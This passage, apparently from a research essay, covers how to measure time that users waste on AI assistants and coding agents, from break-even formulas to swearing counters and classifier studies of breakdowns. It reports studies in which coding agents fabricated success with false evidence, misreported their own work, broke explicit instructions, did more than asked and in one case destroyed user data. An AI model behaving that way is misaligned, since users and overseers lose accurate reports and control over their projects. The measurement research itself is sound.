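where p is now the chance that the user accepts an answer. The break-even point rises from a/h to a/(h − f × r). Suppose that in the running example 10% of accepted answers are wrong and each costs an hour to fix. The expected time goes up from 9.5 minutes to about 14.8, and the acceptance rate needed to break even goes up from 20% to 29%. If each error costs 200 minutes, the expected repair takes as long as doing the task by hand, and no acceptance rate would make the assistant worth using. Since people make mistakes by hand too, f and r should cover only the additional errors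 that come from using the assistant.

Errors that are harder to see get through more often. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined the records of coding agents and found fabricated success in 26% of the failed runs, meaning that the agent claimed to have finished and gave false evidence for it. A user who trusted those claims would have counted the runs as time saved.

Later requests can also break something that already worked. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models in eight-turn coding conversations that introduced new requirements. Depending on the model, behaviour that had been correct earlier broke in 40% to 73% of tasks, and later turns rarely restored it. A user who had already checked that behaviour would have little reason to check it again.

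A measurement that stops after the initial task can miss problems that appear only when the user returns to the work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which people did better on an initial task with coding agents but understood the code less well. Their advantage largely disappeared when they had to extend the code without the agent.

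The person who loses the time may not be the one who used the assistant. Glyph describes a junior developer who believes a wrong answer about a system and builds on it. A senior colleague then has to untangle the misunderstanding, and the lost time adds up twice as fast while both of them work on it. The junior developer's chat history would show one quick and apparently successful exchange.

### Agents that run for hours

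With an agent, *a* depends on what the person does while the agent works. Suppose a task takes a person four hours to do alone. With an agent, they spend 10 minutes giving instructions, the agent works for three hours, and they spend 40 minutes checking the result. If they sit and watch the agent work, each attempt takes 230 minutes of their time, and the agent has to succeed 96% of the time for them to break even. If they do other useful work in the meantime, each attempt takes only 50 minutes of their time, and a 21% success rate is enough.

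Waiting therefore takes little of the user's time if they can leave, but checking still takes a lot. If checking takes two hours, the break-even rate rises from 21% to 54%. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. More than half (55%) found large changes hard to review, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only 38% reported relying on automated tests or similar checks to review agents' code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) also describes current checking as tedious and manual, and proposes that agents produce evidence suited to the task and the user to make the work easier to check. Developers can also check less, which lowers *a* but raises *f*.

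Unattended failures also cause delay. A run that fails after three hours may take less than an hour of someone's attention and still make them miss a deadline. According to *Failure as a Process*, most failed runs continued long after the agent had lost any chance of success. Stopping those runs earlier would save computing power and let users know sooner that they had failed, but would save little attended time. For agents, it makes sense to report attended minutes and elapsed hours separately.

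### Estimating time from transcripts

A company can't ask every user for the values of a, p and h, but it can have a language model estimate them from transcripts. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) describes the best-known attempt. Claude read 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai and estimated, for each one, how many hours a competent professional would need for the tasks the assistant had done and how many minutes the user had spent. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

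Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, given only each task's title and description. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable with so little information, but Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. An assistant is most likely to lose time on short tasks, and overestimating how long they take would tend to hide those losses.

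The test didn't cover the other half of the calculation, the time people spent with Claude. The model is prompted to allow for time spent reading, thinking and even running code elsewhere, but a transcript contains only indirect clues about these. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for checking and other work outside the conversation, and that this may make the true savings smaller. It also notes that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, and sometimes none.

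The method has two further drawbacks for measuring wasted time. First, the prompt covers the tasks the assistant did and includes no instruction to exclude failed work. The three useless formulas in the spreadsheet example could therefore count as ten minutes of professional work completed in seven. Second, Anthropic reports the median conversation for each type of task, so a minority of users who lost a lot of time would not affect the result.

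In a February 2026 note, METR adapted the method and fixed the first of these problems. It used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced that January. One model summarized the agent's actions, and a second estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the net successful output. Work that the user rejected or abandoned counted as zero, and so did time spent setting up the agents.

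To measure time spent with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was running several agents. This method leaves out unattended waiting, but it is crude. A single short message counts as ten minutes. Someone who then spends half an hour reading the agent's code without typing adds nothing after the first window, so the method can miss much of the checking that makes agents time-consuming to use.

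The *time savings factor* is the time without AI divided by the time with it. Suppose someone is active for four hours, spends one of them on failed requests, and completes work that would have taken eight hours by hand. The factor is 2, but it would be 2.7 if the failed hour were left out. Failed requests therefore lower METR's factor, as they should, but the factor doesn't show how much time they took. The model also has to identify failed requests, so the same transcripts could in principle yield an estimate of gross wasted time, which METR did not calculate.

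The factors for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on how much AI actually sped up its staff, partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise skip. One person reviewed eight pieces of finished work and judged that without AI they would not have done three and a half of them, which accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. The estimates of time without AI are also for a general software engineer, while METR's staff specialize in their tasks and would probably have been faster.

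To check the model's estimates, METR compared them with 34 made by people. Staff based 26 of these on their own transcripts and eight on the finished work alone. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones and correlated with them at 0.83, though they tended to be longer. Estimates with errors this large can still distinguish staff who work at about the same speed with AI from staff who work ten times as fast, but they are far too imprecise to detect five wasted minutes in an hour. The human figures were also estimates, not recorded times.

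METR did not separately validate the step that matters most for measuring wasted time, deciding whether a request failed. Its instructions to the model were to look for users saying that something was wrong or asking for another try, and to treat moving on without complaint as success. The model tended to label requests successful even when the user quit. It also assessed each transcript separately, so it could not identify a retry when a user gave up on one session and started again in another.

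## Behavioural signs of trouble: rewording, interruption, swearing and leaving

METR's method needs a language model to read every transcript, which is expensive for a product with millions of users. Companies therefore have good reason to look for signs of trouble that are cheaper to detect, such as users rewording a request, pressing the stop button or swearing. A simple program can count these without interpreting the conversation, but users can do any of them when nothing has gone wrong.

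### Search engines

Search engines record each query, its time and any clicks on the results, but rarely whether people got what they wanted. For a long time, clicks were the best-known evidence of satisfaction, but people also click on pages that turn out to be useless.

Hassan and colleagues, in *Beyond Clicks* (2013), used people's next queries to predict whether they were satisfied with their search. Their simplest rule infers dissatisfaction when someone sends a similar query within a short time, such as five minutes. A model using only query information predicted satisfaction better than models based on clicks, and a model using both did best.

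The rule would pick up "total sales by region" followed a minute later by "total sales by region formula". But it would also pick up "hotels in Turin" followed by "hotels in Milan", even if the person was comparing the two cities and liked both answers. It would miss anyone who changed their wording completely or tried again the next morning.

Leaving is harder to interpret. Search researchers call it abandonment when someone clicks on nothing and doesn't search again, and they generally used to count it as a bad sign. In 2009, Li, Huffman and Tokuda of Google described *good abandonment*, in which the results page answers the question. Someone who looks up the weather and sees the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click. They have reached their goal, so they haven't abandoned the task in the stricter sense of giving up on it. Such cases potentially made up a significant share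 of abandoned queries, and a larger share on phones than on PCs.

This problem is much bigger with chatbots, because the answer appears in the chat and most successes end with the user simply leaving. The person with the spreadsheet closed the chat after three bad formulas. If the third formula had worked, they would probably have closed it too, and the log would show the same three requests.

### Voice assistants

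People often repeat themselves when a voice assistant mishears them. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (2020), Ponnusamy and colleagues at Amazon used this to find "defects", interactions in which the company's assistant Alexa failed the user. They pooled anonymised requests from millions of customers and looked for rewordings that tended to succeed. If many people asked for a song by half its title, failed, and then succeeded with the full title, the system could learn to substitute the full title automatically. In live tests, this reduced the defect rate by more than 30% for the rewordings it handled.

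Pooling data from many users makes the inference more reliable. One person's second request might be a change of mind, but if thousands of people make the same change after the same request, there is probably a fault. The method therefore works best for common requests and can do little for unusual ones that fail.

Some repeated requests are signs of success. A person who says "turn it up" three times may be getting what they want each time. Interruptions can be ambiguous too. A user might say "stop" because the assistant is reading out the wrong recipe, or because an alarm has woken them.

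### Buttons, gaps and long sessions

Chatbots and coding agents give users more ways to show displeasure. *Pushback* means visibly correcting, rejecting or interrupting the assistant's work. Products can record some pushback as button presses, and can also record the time between messages.

| What the product records | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user presses "regenerate" | The answer was bad | They want several slogans to choose from |
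| The user stops an answer halfway | The answer was going wrong | They already have what they need |
| The user interrupts an agent | The agent misunderstood the job | They have remembered another requirement |
| The user undoes an edit | The edit was faulty | They are comparing two versions |
| The next message comes quickly | The user rejected the answer at a glance | The answer was short and clear |
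| The next message comes slowly | The user had to check or repair the answer | They went to lunch |

Interruptions can save time. Suppose two agents misread the same instruction. One displays its plan, and the user stops it after a minute. The other works out of sight for 20 minutes and delivers a result that the user throws away. Counting interruptions would make the first agent look worse, although it wasted far less of the user's time.

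Counting rejected edits also doesn't measure how much time each one took. A developer can dismiss a bad suggestion in two seconds or discover after ten minutes of reading that it won't work, and each counts as one rejection. If the developer keeps the edit and repairs it by hand, a count of undone edits misses the problem.

Session length is easy to record but is among the hardest measures in the table to interpret. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, point out in *BoRP* that a long session can reflect either immersion or confusion. Someone might exchange 40 messages with a chatbot because they are enjoying planning a novel or because they still can't fix their printer. A short session might mean that the user got a quick answer or left without one. More effort sometimes goes with better work, as it did for the research summaries that Imai and colleagues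 studied, so a company that tried to shorten every session could make some of them worse.

The more direct alternatives also have problems. Sun and colleagues describe explicit feedback as sparse, and retention (whether people keep using the product) as too slow to guide rapid changes. Combining signals helps somewhat. For example, forty messages sent a minute apart, repeating nearly the same request, look much more like the printer case than the novel case.

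### The swearing detector in Claude Code

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the readable source code of its coding agent Claude Code. A company spokesperson confirmed the leak, according to *Inside Claude Code*. The roughly 512,000 lines included a short rule that scans users' prompts for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating". Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the program appears to log a match as the user expressing negativity. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

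The developer Alex Kim, who wrote about the code in *The Claude Code Source Leak* (31 March 2026), told the magazine that Anthropic might use such a crude method to save money. Matching words costs practically nothing, while having a language model check every prompt would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. Kim said that a match doesn't change the model's replies. The rule provides a "product health metric" showing whether frustration is rising or falling from one release to the next. Critics worried more about the privacy of such records than about their accuracy.

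The rule is a *regular expression*, a pattern that a program uses to search text. What appears to be a copy is in *ai-agent 0.88.0* (docs.rs), a third-party toolkit inspired by the leak. The pattern ignores case and matches only whole words and fixed phrases. These include "wtf", "ffs", "horrible", "awful", "this sucks", "screw this" and "damn it", as well as stronger swearing. The invented messages below show what it would do.

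| Message | Match? | Is the user frustrated with the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| "wtf, you deleted my tests" | Yes | Yes |
| "This is so frustrating" | Yes | Probably |
| "This is very frustrating" | No | Probably |
| "Useless. I've told you about the dates three times" | No | Yes |
| "It still adds up every region" | No | Probably |
| "omfg it works" | Yes | No |
| "Tidy up this awful function I wrote in 2019" | Yes | No |

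The pattern matches "this sucks" but not "it sucks", and "damn it" but not "dammit". It contains only English, so it would miss someone who swears in Polish. Adding more words would catch more frustrated users but also produce more false alarms. For example, adding "useless" would flag ordinary requests, because programmers often ask for useless code to be removed.

Keyword rules have also done badly in task-oriented dialogue systems, where they found only a small fraction of users' frustration, according to 2025 research cited by Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*.

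A rule that misses most frustrated messages could still show a trend. Suppose users send a million messages, 5% of them in frustration, and the rule matches 10% of the frustrated messages and 0.3% of the calm ones. It produces 7,850 matches, of which 5,000 are correct. If the next release is worse and the share of frustrated messages rises to 6%, the rule produces 8,820 matches. That is a 12% rise in matches, which correctly shows that frustration increased but understates the actual rise of 20%.

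Counting swearing to track frustration works only if people keep swearing at the same rate when frustrated. If a release attracts many new users who swear more readily, the count will rise even if the product hasn't changed. The count could also fall because the angriest users have left.

### How many people swear at chatbots

In November 2026, the analytics company Searchable reported that 33% of American users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year (company summary in NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*). About 19.1 of every 10,000 words that Americans typed or said to the chatbots were derogatory.

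24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* explains that this was an analysis of 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, although some news reports called it a survey. Counting words in messages avoids relying on people to remember and admit that they swore. The one-third figure may not hold for the whole country if the people who wrote those messages differ from other users.

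Asking people gives a higher figure. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey by the software company Tidio in which most people said they had sworn at a chatbot at least once. The results may not conflict, since "at least once" covers more than the past year. Tidio also found that people are often rude and polite in the same conversation, so a "thank you" doesn't prove that everything went well.

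Swearing often follows a failure. In Searchable's data, 52% of the hostile messages came after the chatbot ignored instructions, gave a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request (葉, 2026, *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*). Another 8% came after it refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. Those users were presumably annoyed, but some of the refusals may have been correct. The remaining 40% had some other cause.

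Counting swearing misses many failures, though. Two-thirds of users apparently went a year without swearing, and some of their requests almost certainly failed. Habits also differ between groups, so the fact that men used 33% more derogatory language than women doesn't show that chatbots failed men 33% more often.

Searchable also found that the chatbots resolved 31% of complaints that contained swearing by the end of the conversation, compared with 41% of calm corrections. 24 Канал presents this as evidence that rudeness makes results worse. The gap could equally arise because people swear more when a problem is hard to fix, or because angry messages contain less useful detail than calm corrections.

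An experiment by Luo and colleagues provides some evidence against the idea that models do worse simply because a user sounds annoyed. They had a language model rewrite 353 spoken tasks to sound impatient while keeping all the necessary information. Across eight voice models, the change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 3.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.6, within the margin the researchers had set for no meaningful effect. But the rewritten tasks contained no insults and each was a single request, so real abuse in a long conversation could still affect accuracy.

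### Testing the next message against users' own labels

A better test of these signals compares them with what users say they felt. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, using an existing collection of real ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The English part contained 107 conversations and 824 user messages, 147 of which (17.8%) came directly after a marked reply.

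The researchers tested whether a program could pick out those 147 messages. They tried small language models trained on part of the data, GPT-5.1 (now an older model) with written instructions, and outlier detection, which converts text into numbers and looks for unusual cases. The input was the assistant's reply, the user's next message, or the next message together with either the reply or the user's previous message.

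The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying reply, and *recall* is the share of all messages following a dissatisfying reply that the program flags. The area is roughly the average precision as the program flags more messages, until it has found every one that followed a dissatisfying reply. Random guessing would score 17.8%.

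| What the program sees | Small trained model (BERT-small) | GPT-5.1 without examples | One outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's reply | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| The user's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| The reply and the next message | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

Even at the best score, about two out of three flags would be wrong on average. The user's next message contains some information about dissatisfaction, but much less than one might expect. The small model did almost as well from the assistant's reply alone.

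For the outlier detector in the table, adding the user's previous message raised the score from 20.0% to 32.8%. One user who asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop marked the reply as dissatisfying and wrote only "SHORTER" in response. That word reveals very little by itself, and a search-style rule would find no similarity between the user's two messages. Another dissatisfied user, who was collecting unusual uses for a brick, wrote "10 more" and then "5 more", as someone enjoying the list might.

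Repetition was an even less reliable sign of dissatisfaction in other languages. A dissatisfied Polish user repeated a request for an election calculation almost word for word, but the detector did not pick up the dissatisfaction. A Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme and explained again which one they meant, but did not mark the reply as dissatisfying. Adding the previous message did not clearly help in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. Saito and colleagues had only 6 to 26 conversations in each of these languages, so the difference may come from the small samples.

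The English sample is small too, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have made the trained models look slightly better than they are. The design also leaves out users who left after a bad answer, because they sent no next message to examine. When users give no sign of a failure, better analysis of their next messages won't detect it either.

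### Frustration in the voice

Voice assistants could in principle use tone as well as words. Many lose the tone because they convert speech to text before passing it to a language model. Newer *voice-native* models process the sound directly. Luo and colleagues tested whether eight of them could detect mild frustration in a voice.

Each of the 353 tasks had four versions, combining neutral or impatient wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. Eight models had to ignore the words and label the voice neutral or frustrated. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices correctly. Yet seven of the eight recognised strong anger in 73% to 100% of the clips in which actors performed it, so they could detect some emotion in speech.

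The models relied heavily on the words despite instructions not to. They labelled between 40% and 75% of clips with impatient wording and a neutral voice as frustrated. A company that used these labels to measure tone would mostly be measuring vocabulary, much as the Claude Code pattern does.

The researchers could examine the internal calculations of two of the models. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to tell from these calculations which of two recordings of the same task had the frustrated voice. It was right 67% of the time for one model and 69% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures dropped to 61% and 54% at the point where the models begin their answers, and the second was no better than chance. Information about the voice was therefore present early but had little influence on the label. It may be possible to train models to use this information,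 but the researchers didn't try.

People did better than the models, but not by enough to make tone a reliable signal. Ten listeners judged short excerpts and were right 65.3% of the time. They labelled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. If 100 of every 1,000 requests came from frustrated users, a detector that matched these listeners would flag 56 of those 100 and 225 of the other 900, so four out of five flags would be false alarms. The researchers had asked the speech program for strong frustration, but the voices sounded only mildly frustrated. Real users may sound more frustrated, which would make detection easier.

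## Using language models to find breakdowns in large sets of conversations

A message such as "10 more" is ambiguous by itself, but someone who reads the whole conversation can often tell whether the user was pleased. People would need months to read thousands of conversations, but a model-based classifier can do it much faster. Three studies from 2026 used such classifiers, two on conversations with coding agents and one on ordinary Claude.ai chats. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers told the classifier to count.

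### Extracting breakdowns and checking them

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for breakdowns in 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents from 1,639 public software projects. Some developers used an agent inside a code editor, and others through the *command line*, a window for typing instructions to the computer. The researchers counted a breakdown only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back.

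The researchers used GPT-5.4, which is no longer a current model, for all three steps of the analysis. It first read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth message may refer to an instruction in the third, and wrote a record of every breakdown it found. Each record had to describe what the developer wanted, what the agent did instead, how the developer responded and what extra work or delay followed, with quotations from the session as evidence.

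Although the model was instructed to leave out doubtful cases and not to guess what developers were thinking, nearly half of the 29,896 records it produced were unsupported.

Tang and colleagues read 100 of these records and found that the model made two recurring mistakes. Sometimes it applied its own standards for how an agent should behave. For example, it might count editing a file without asking as a failure, although the developer had shown no sign of minding. At other times it treated missing evidence as a failure. If the agent wrote that it would update a file and no update appeared in the log, the model might record that the agent had done nothing, even though many products store edits outside the chat.

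In the second step, the model therefore judged each record using only the quotations in it and a list of eight known kinds of mistake. It kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%. Among the rejected records, 42% relied mainly on the model's own standards and 58% on things the log could not show. When the researchers removed the list in a test, the share of records that passed rose from 56% to 74%. They checked 30 of the additional records by hand, and 27 were wrong.

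Two experts then reviewed 200 of the records that had passed and judged 93% to be real breakdowns, with an uncertainty range of 89% to 96%. To check for missed breakdowns, the researchers rated the process's coverage of 30 sessions from 0 to 2, averaging 1.77. This is a good score, but it covers only breakdowns that developers complained about in the chat, so the results would not include cases where a developer fixed the agent's code without mentioning it.

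The researchers also used a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, to repeat the whole process on 500 sessions. It found 362 breakdowns, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4, and most of the labels had similar distributions. The results therefore don't depend much on the quirks of one model, although both could share some biases.

### What went wrong in the coding sessions

In the third step, the model labelled the form, cause, cost and resolution of each breakdown. The forms are listed below, with examples from the sessions.

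| What the agent did | Share of breakdowns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer told it not to |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer apparently wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Declared ten out of ten tasks complete, after which the feature failed |
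| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the current code |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | Changed the slide format when asked why one slide was in landscape |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | Used a symbol that the developer's command line did not accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a breakdown can have more than one form. The most common cause was a failure to follow a clear instruction (36.5%). In 15.4% of cases the developer's instruction left something unspecified, and in 26.9% the model could not determine the cause.

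According to the labels, 90.5% of breakdowns required extra effort from the developer and reduced their trust without damaging the project. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 breakdowns, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent repeatedly changed a login system's settings and destroyed existing users' data.

These severity labels are the least reliable in the study. Two researchers independently labelled 100 breakdowns, agreed on the severity of 71%, and then settled their differences. The model matched their final labels only 64% of the time. If those 100 were typical, the model would have put about 90 of them in the effort-and-trust category. Since only 64 of its 100 labels were right, at least 26 of those 90 would have belonged in another category. Some may have had no effect on the developer, and others may have caused reversible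 damage. The true share of breakdowns in the effort-and-trust category could therefore be well below 90%. The finding that damage was rarely hard to reverse is more reliable, because the share of breakdowns with such damage stayed below 2% with either model.

The effort-and-trust category should contain most of the wasted time, but it doesn't separate small losses from large ones, so a developer who typed one annoyed sentence gets the same label as one who lost an afternoon.

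Tang and colleagues also report that the model found a visible resolution in only 9.3% of the 16,118 breakdowns. In 91.5% of those resolutions, or about 1,400 cases, the developer had to correct the agent. In another 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself without being told. Some of the other 90.7% of breakdowns may also have been resolved, because developers often report a failure but say nothing when the next attempt works.

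The 91.5% also follows partly from the definition of a breakdown, which required the developer to push back. Mistakes that an agent fixed before the developer objected would usually be missing from the data, so the figure can't measure how often agents correct themselves.

Breakdowns became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share involved agents breaking instructions or misreporting their work. After a session with at least one breakdown, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of containing another, compared with 34% after a session without any. Agents may have repeated the same mistakes, or some projects may have been harder than others.

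### Counting pushback message by message

Researchers can also classify every message a user sends. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and published their logs. The collection was first released in April 2026 and had roughly tripled in size by September. Tang and colleagues took 5,785 sessions from it, 28% of the total in their own study, so agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were separate.

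| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | about 6,000 | almost 18,000 |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | 4.5% |
| Turns in which the user pushed back | 41% | 45.7% |
| Agent-written code that survived into the developer's saved work | 44.3% | 59.4% |

The September pushback figure covers corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. Adding interruptions brings it to 50.2%.

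Tang and colleagues found only about five breakdowns per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, the kind that *SWE-chat* collects. The gap between 5 and 41 comes mostly from differences in what the two papers count. *SWE-chat* counts each complaint separately, and a single breakdown can lead to several. Tang and colleagues also discarded records with weak evidence. Baumann and colleagues counted changes of mind as corrections, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". A change of mind can take up a developer's time, but it doesn't mean the agent did anything wrong.

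*SWE-chat* also instructed its classifier to lean towards pushback in doubtful cases if a message contained words such as "undo", "wrong" or "broken". This brings back some of the problems with keyword matching, because a developer who writes "the login page is broken, can you find out why?" may be starting a new task rather than pushing back.

Two people labelled 90 messages for whether the user was pushing back, and agreed on 94% of them. The chosen model matched the human labels on 79 of 100 messages. A larger model matched 83, but it would have cost too much to run because the classifier had to reread the earlier conversation for every message. If the 79% applies to the whole collection, the model would flag about 46 of every 100 messages and mislabel 21. If all 21 mistakes were false alarms, only 25 messages would contain pushback, and if all were misses, 67 would. False alarms and misses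 probably cancel out to some extent, so the overall rate is likely to be closer to the true rate than these extremes suggest, but the label on any one message is much less reliable.

Some of the interruptions probably saved time, as in the earlier example of the agent that displayed its plan. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last thing the agent did was finish its plan and prepare to start work, although this step accounts for only 0.1% of everything agents did. Developers were apparently reading the plan and redirecting the agent before it changed any code.

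The share of code that survives is a more objective measure, because a program can compare what the agent wrote with what the developer saved. By September, developers had deleted 29.8% of the agents' lines without replacing them, and agents had overwritten 8.1% themselves. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in any form. But the amount of surviving code is a poor measure of the time developers lose, since one bad line that survives can take an afternoon to find.

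The rise from 44.3% to 59.4% may partly reflect better agents, but the collection also grew from 205 projects to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The 44.3% and 59.4% figures are probably both too high, because developers who abandon everything the agent wrote don't save the log.

### Friction in ordinary chats

Shao and colleagues studied a random sample of conversations on the Claude.ai website over two weeks in April and May 2026. The sample excluded Claude Code. They wrote the questions for the classifier but never saw the conversations, because Anthropic's analysis tool Clio returns only grouped results to protect users' privacy.

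The classifier first had to decide whether a conversation contained any friction, such as a misunderstanding, a wrong answer or a failed attempt. This step produced the figure of 49.7% given earlier. The classifier then described where the friction came from:

| Source of the friction | Share | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 19.4% | The request left out something important |
| The model | 38.6% | The task was beyond the model's abilities, or the model made something up |
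| Both | 42.0% | The user left something out and the model misread the request |

A final label described the outcome as productive, unproductive or *mixed*, meaning some progress but with significant difficulty or with problems left over.

Shao and colleagues report these outcomes by topic and user response, but give no overall figure for unproductive friction. An upper limit can be calculated from their other numbers. Users made direct repairs, correcting the misunderstanding or supplying what was missing, in 49.7% of the conversations with friction (by coincidence the same percentage as above), and 61.8% of these repairs ended productively. So at least 31% of the friction was productive, and at most 69%, or about 34% of all conversations, was unproductive or mixed. The true figure must be lower, because some of the other responses were productive too.

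Friction labeled productive can still waste time. In the version of the spreadsheet case where the last formula works, the classifier would probably have labeled the friction productive despite the five wasted minutes. The outcome label describes how a conversation turned out, so it can't be used to separate useful minutes from wasted ones.

When users responded to friction by challenging the model's reasoning, 81.5% of the outcomes were productive. The share was 80.3% when they asked for something simpler and 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Users reworded or repeated their requests in 22.3% of the conversations with friction, and this ended unproductively more often than other responses did. Changing the wording was unproductive in 19.8% of cases, and rewording after removing an image was unproductive in 40.4%.

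These comparisons can't show how much it would help users to tell the assistant what was wrong instead of rewording their request, though that advice seems sensible. Someone who corrects a factual error already knows the right answer, while someone who keeps rewording may not know what went wrong, and their problem may be harder to solve whatever they do.

Restarting looks rare, at 0.8% of the conversations with friction, but this figure counts only restarts within the same chat. As with METR's transcripts, a retry in a new chat would look like a separate conversation, and perhaps like an immediate success. Laban and colleagues recommend retrying in a new chat, so people who follow this good advice would make the restart figure too low and the product look better than it is.

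### How well the chat labels were tested

Shao and colleagues tested each of their questions on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. At first the classifier's answers matched the researchers' labels 56% of the time. The researchers then revised the instructions until the answers matched their labels on every conversation.

This shows that the final instructions worked for those ten examples, but not how well they would work for others. Even if they had labeled ten out of ten fresh examples correctly, their true accuracy could still be about 72%. The researchers also ran the questions on 10,000 other WildChat conversations, but only to check that the answers varied enough to be useful. They had no access to the Claude.ai conversations, so they could not check any labels against them.

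Classifying a short exchange correctly can require knowledge that the annotator lacks. In one published example, a user learning Thai knew that *hiu* was used to say "I'm hungry" and asked whether a similar phrase meant thirsty. The assistant replied that *hiu* means only hungry and gave a different word for thirsty, but the everyday Thai for thirsty is *hiu nam*. The example is labeled "mixed", with an explanation that the assistant used inconsistent terms but no mention that its answer was wrong.

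The study also had no second pass like the one that removed 46% of the records from the coding sessions. Shao and colleagues asked different questions about different conversations, so their error rate may differ. But their opening question includes "unmet expectations", which requires the classifier to infer what the user expected. The model in the other study often applied its own standards when making that judgment. The 49.7% figure is best read as a rough estimate under a broad definition.

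### From episodes to minutes

All three studies count breakdowns, messages or conversations with friction, but none estimates how many minutes users wasted. The labels in the coding sessions are compatible with an average loss of either one minute or ten minutes per breakdown, so developers could have lost about 270 hours or about 2,700 hours to the 16,118 breakdowns.

Counting messages doesn't solve this. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, used recorded sessions to build simulated users who could work through the same tasks with other agents. The researchers scored each replay by the share of the user's goals that the agent met, multiplied by

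(messages from the real user + 1) / (messages from the simulated user + 1)

Both counts leave out the opening request. If the real user sent five more messages and the simulated user sent only two, the score doubles. The score rewards agents that need less steering, which is useful for comparing them. An agent instructed to avoid actions that the real user had objected to won 66.3% of comparisons against one instructed to repeat them, counting ties as half a win. But a one-word "yes" lowers the score as much as a complaint that took 20 minutes of testing to write.

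To convert breakdowns into minutes, a company would have to know what the user was doing between messages. If a developer asks for a list to be split into numbered pages and the agent builds endless scrolling instead, the time lost depends on what the developer was doing before the next message.

| Time | What happens | What an ordinary log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:02 | The developer writes the request | When the request was sent |
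| 10:02–10:05 | The agent works while the developer watches | The agent's actions |
| 10:05–10:09 | The developer answers an email | Nothing |
| 10:09–10:12 | The developer tests the page and finds the mistake | Nothing |
| 10:12–10:13 | The developer writes a correction | When the correction was sent |

The developer spent two minutes writing the request, three waiting and three checking the result, so the failed attempt took eight minutes. The correction counts as part of the next attempt. Measuring from one message to the next gives 11 minutes, which includes the time spent on the email but leaves out the time spent writing the request.

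Baumann and colleagues measured session length but excluded gaps of more than two minutes with no logged activity, so they would count only the three minutes when the agent was working. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) would count ten minutes for the request and another ten for the correction, because the messages fall in different ten-minute windows. These methods can be wrong by more than half for a single failure, though such errors may matter less for the whole sessions or days they were designed to measure.

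A better estimate would need several kinds of data that most logs lack:

- when the user was typing, reading the answer or testing the result, including in other programs
- which of the user's chats and sessions belong to the same task
- whether anything from the failed attempt ended up in the finished work
- whether the user was doing something else while the agent ran

Many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, adding up their running times gives three hours, although the developer spent only one.

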